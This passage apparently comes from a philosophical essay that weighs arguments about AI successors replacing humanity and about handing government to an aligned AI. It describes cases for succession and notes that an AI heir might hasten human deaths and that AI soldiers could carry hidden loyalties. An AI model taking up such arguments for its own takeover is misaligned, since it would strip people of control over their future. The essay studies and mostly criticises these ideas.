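Alexander rejects successionism, but he is less opposed to AI successors if they replace humans peacefully. He would be most willing to accept AIs that didn't want to replace us by force. He also hopes they would be conscious, be distinct individuals rather than a hive mind, and care about art, science and philosophy. He can imagine being content with a galaxy of robots who remember humans fondly and have their own art and political squabbles, but he would regard it as a catastrophe if an unconscious AI turned the galaxy into paperclips. He thinks the default outcome lies somewhere in between, and that people would have to work to get successors he could accept. He doubts that humans could keep up by merging with AI, because teams of humans and computers beat computers alone at chess for only about ten years.

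Others defend partiality openly. People in the dispute over AI art argue about whether AI systems really learn as humans do, but *It's OK to be biased towards humans* suggests that artists would probably still object to being replaced by future systems that did learn that way, from lawfully acquired material. Someone might likewise accept that an AI is conscious and still want humans to inherit the Earth. That preference is open to debunking, because it may come from the species loyalty that Caviola and colleagues measured. It would have independent support if belonging to the human community gave people reasons to favour one another, as family relationships plausibly do. But most humans are strangers to one another, which weakens the comparison with families.

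*How to prevent the coming inhuman future* proposes as a basic moral principle that a future has moral worth for us only if we can recognize it as human. It argues that the more future beings differ from us, the less we can judge what is good or bad for them, and raises the question of what murder would mean for a digital mind that can copy itself without limit. That difficulty is a good reason to be careful about creating such minds. But if one of them could suffer, its suffering would matter even if we found the rest of its life incomprehensible. The principle is also vulnerable to debunking, because people often recoil from unfamiliar things that turn out to be harmless.

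### Valuable to whom?

Sigal Samuel, writing in Vox, rejects the idea that humans should make way for a more valuable species. She asks "more valuable to whom?" and answers that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. If she is right, there is no cosmic point of view from which something else could matter more than us, so successionists can't appeal to one to argue that people should step aside.

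Debunking only slightly weakens this argument. Evolution may have caused humans to value one another, but Samuel thinks there is no separate fact about our worth that evolution could have caused us to miss. The argument depends on a theory of what value is, which people can examine without asking who benefits from it.

Samuel's claim doesn't fully answer Shiller, however, because his artificial beings would have lives that were good *for them*, which is value to someone. She would have to add that we have no duty to create new beings just because they would enjoy their lives, as the person-affecting view from the previous section holds. Her claim also doesn't protect humans in their present form. She points out that the farming diet reshaped our jaws, and she wants a new humanism that asks what we would like to become. Humans could change a great deal, so long as the choice was theirs.

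### Faggella's better torch

Daniel Faggella's case for a worthy successor depends on the cosmic point of view that Samuel rejects. She reports that he thinks consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He thinks we should let AI spread it if AI could do so much further than humans can and produce kinds of bliss and moral value we can't imagine.

Faggella also values *potentia*, a term he takes from the philosopher Spinoza. It covers all the powers that help a living thing persist, from claws and eyesight to language and science. He wants these powers to keep growing, and a worthy successor would have far more of them than humans do.

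But power isn't good in itself. A virus gains potentia when it becomes resistant to a drug, and a dictator gains it when he builds a larger army. Faggella's argument, like the one from thermodynamics, needs a judgment about what the power is for. Consciousness is a better candidate for something worth spreading, but his image of humanity as a torch undermines his case, because one torch can light another without going out. If the flame is what matters, it is better for both humans and their successors to carry it. To show that humans should give way, he would have to add that they use up resources or hinder their successors. His argument would then be a version of Shiller's, with the same difficulties.

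Faggella's claim about unimaginable kinds of value is especially vulnerable to debunking, because nobody can examine value they can't imagine and judge whether it is worth having. If his confidence in the claim came from a longing for cosmic importance, little else would support it.

### AI as insurance against extinction

A less ambitious argument for succession is that AI is the most likely way for any intelligence to survive. Its premises are that humans will probably destroy themselves, that AI would last longer, and that some intelligent life is better than none. The successionist commenter who doesn't work in AI made a similar argument. His fear of extinction may have made it attractive to him, but others can check its factual premises by studying nuclear war, pandemics and the dangers of AI.

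What survives matters as well as how long it lasts. Suppose humans have a 50 percent chance of long-term survival without AI successors, and AI successors have a 90 percent chance. If the successors are as likely as not to be conscious, the chance that conscious life continues through them is 45 percent. On these made-up numbers, someone who wants conscious life to continue should favor humans over AI successors.

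The argument also supports something weaker than succession. People could prepare an AI to carry on if humanity died out, much as they name heirs in their wills and go on living. This would have its own dangers, since an AI that stood to inherit the world might have a reason to hasten our deaths. Still, someone who fears extinction has more reason to want an heir in reserve than to want humans to step aside now.

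### Acting before we know

A civilization of AIs that felt nothing would be worthless by Shiller's standard, and it would lack the flame Faggella wanted to spread. Alexander hopes that anything intelligent enough to outcompete us will be conscious, but he warns that consciousness may come with only a few of the many useful ways to process information. Shiller grants that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know that we had created conscious minds. He calls the objection precarious, though, because science may one day remove the doubt. If it does, anyone who relied on this objection alone would lose their reason to oppose succession.

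Uncertainty about AI consciousness can also support succession. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) raise the possibility that the interests of near-future AI systems, individually or in aggregate, could outweigh human interests. If there were a 10 percent chance that AIs would be conscious, and their civilization would then be worth 20 times as much as ours, replacing ourselves with them would have twice the expected value of a human future.

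But even if succession has a positive expected value, it may be better to wait for more information. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that succession would be better than a human future by 100 units, and a 40 percent chance that it would be worse by 100. Going ahead now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. If some years of research would let people tell with 90 percent accuracy whether succession would be better, and they went ahead only if the answer was favourable, they would go ahead rightly 54 percent of the time and wrongly 4 percent of the time. Waiting would then have an expected value of 0.54 × 100 − 0.04 × 100 = 50, so it is the better choice unless the delay itself loses more than 30 units of value.

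This argument applies even to a successionist with no loyalty to humans, because if he wants worthy successors, he has a reason to wait until he can recognize them. But it depends on people being able to wait, which fatalists deny. OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits could keep the choice open. OpenAI has a commercial interest in reassuring the public, but its motives don't affect the strength of the case for waiting.

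Lack of consent is a separate objection, because succession without it could be wrong even if it turned out well. Expecting a better result does not normally justify taking away someone's life or her say in how others govern her. This principle protects AI enthusiasts and their opponents from each other, and a society of conscious machines would have reason to adopt it, although a debunker might trace it to the need for control. It rules out succession by force, but not Shiller's proposal, so long as people choose freely.

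### Keeping what is already valuable

In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that if something is valuable, we have a reason to keep that particular thing. Someone who cares only about the total amount of value would replace it whenever something better came along.

If a museum director burned a good painting to make room for a slightly better one, the collection would improve, but many people would think she had done something wrong. Cohen wasn't writing about AI, but humanity plausibly has the same kind of value, which would give us a reason to keep it however happy its replacements would be. Shiller's reply about diversity doesn't answer this objection, because a more varied collection doesn't bring back the burned painting.

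Cohen's argument makes succession harder to justify, but he accepted that the reason it gives can be outweighed, so a large enough improvement might still justify replacement.

Cohen's principle also looks a lot like status quo bias, which may explain why people wince at the burned painting. But the principle applies to valuable things we have never seen, and it would also give people a reason to preserve an AI civilization that had flourished for a thousand years, so it isn't species loyalty in disguise. Its support comes mainly from intuitions about examples, which makes it easier to challenge than the argument for waiting.

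### Should an aligned AI rule for our benefit?

Handoverism avoids most of these problems because it is meant to serve human interests. Alexander asks readers to imagine a perfectly aligned AI running in the 2028 presidential election against four well-known human politicians. It can't lie, has no self-interest, and has policies closer to the reader's own than any rival's. He points out that white people who voted for Barack Obama can't have cared much whether the president looked like them. He also thinks bad politicians cause people to lose their lives, wealth and freedom, so people who turn down a better ruler suffer for it.

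If voters knew all this, many would have good reason to choose the AI. But Alexander stipulates that they know it, and real voters would need evidence. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that supporters of handing over decisions point to self-driving cars. They say it makes sense for people to drive much less once there is statistical evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. Statistics can settle this question because cars make millions of trips and everyone agrees that crashes are bad. But we don't have millions of civilizations to compare, and voters disagree about a country's goals as well as how to reach them.

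Mills linked Dario Amodei to the wish to cede decisions to AI. In a reply printed in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei wrote that people have defended autocracy since ancient times as faster or better than democracy, and that even if this were true, nobody should sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same argument "applies word for word" to government by AI. He is more open to letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

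Ruxandra Teslo asks where most of humanity would consent to a handover. The answer depends on the kind of handover. A country that amended its constitution and elected an AI for four years would have consented about as much as countries ever do, and could choose someone else at the next election. Under the arrangement Alexander calls "God", people would consent once, and their great-grandchildren could never revisit the decision.

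Teslo also doubts that a comfortable life under such a ruler would be a good one. People would have no say in where their civilization was going, and she finds no satisfying account of how they would still be useful to one another. A handoverist has promised to serve human interests, and self-government is one of them if people want it and their lives would be emptier without it. So he can't dismiss her objection as pride. Alexander can reply that people also want health and safety, and may reasonably give up some self-government to get them, but they can choose this for themselves only if they keep the power to refuse.

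Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, doubts that any ruler could be aligned with everyone. In Zhou's view, every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, so any permanent settlement creates permanent losers who are right to reject it. Democracies also produce losers, but those losers can win the next election. The objection therefore applies fully to "God" but hardly at all to an AI president with a fixed term.

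The case for Alexander's mildest proposal, AI soldiers loyal to democracy, rests only on the claims that machines will replace human soldiers and that any human who commanded them could seize power. Someone could accept both without thinking that AI governs better. But just as officials with vetoes could conspire, engineers could secretly make the machines loyal to themselves. The proposal would therefore need independent inspectors who could detect hidden loyalties.

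If Mowshowitz is right that the only better alternative to handover is not building superintelligence, loyal AI soldiers may be the best people could do once someone had built it. So this part of Alexander's case depends on the belief that someone will build it. Fatalism may distort that belief, but evidence about treaties and pauses can correct it.

| Argument | Key premise | Exposure to debunking |
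|---|---|---|
| *For succession* | | |
| Artificial beings would live better lives | Ending humanity would cost people little | Moderate; readers can judge the cost themselves |
| Favouring humans is speciesist | Being human is no reason to favour someone | Low, but doesn't support succession by itself |
| AI would be a worthy successor | More consciousness and potentia make a better heir | High where the promised value is unimaginable |
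| AI is likelier to survive | Humans will probably destroy themselves | Moderate; evidence can correct the forecast |
| *Against succession* | | |
| Machines may feel nothing | A future without experience is worthless | Low, but new evidence could answer it |
| People haven't consented | A better result doesn't justify force | Low |
| We may know more later | Waiting is possible and not too costly | Low |
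| We should keep valuable things | Better replacements don't cancel the loss | Moderate; may reflect status quo bias |
| Value is always value to someone | There is no cosmic point of view | Low |
| *On handover* | | |
| An aligned AI would govern better | People can verify that it is aligned | Moderate; pride or fatalism may lower the standard of proof |
| People should govern themselves | Self-government is a human interest | Low |
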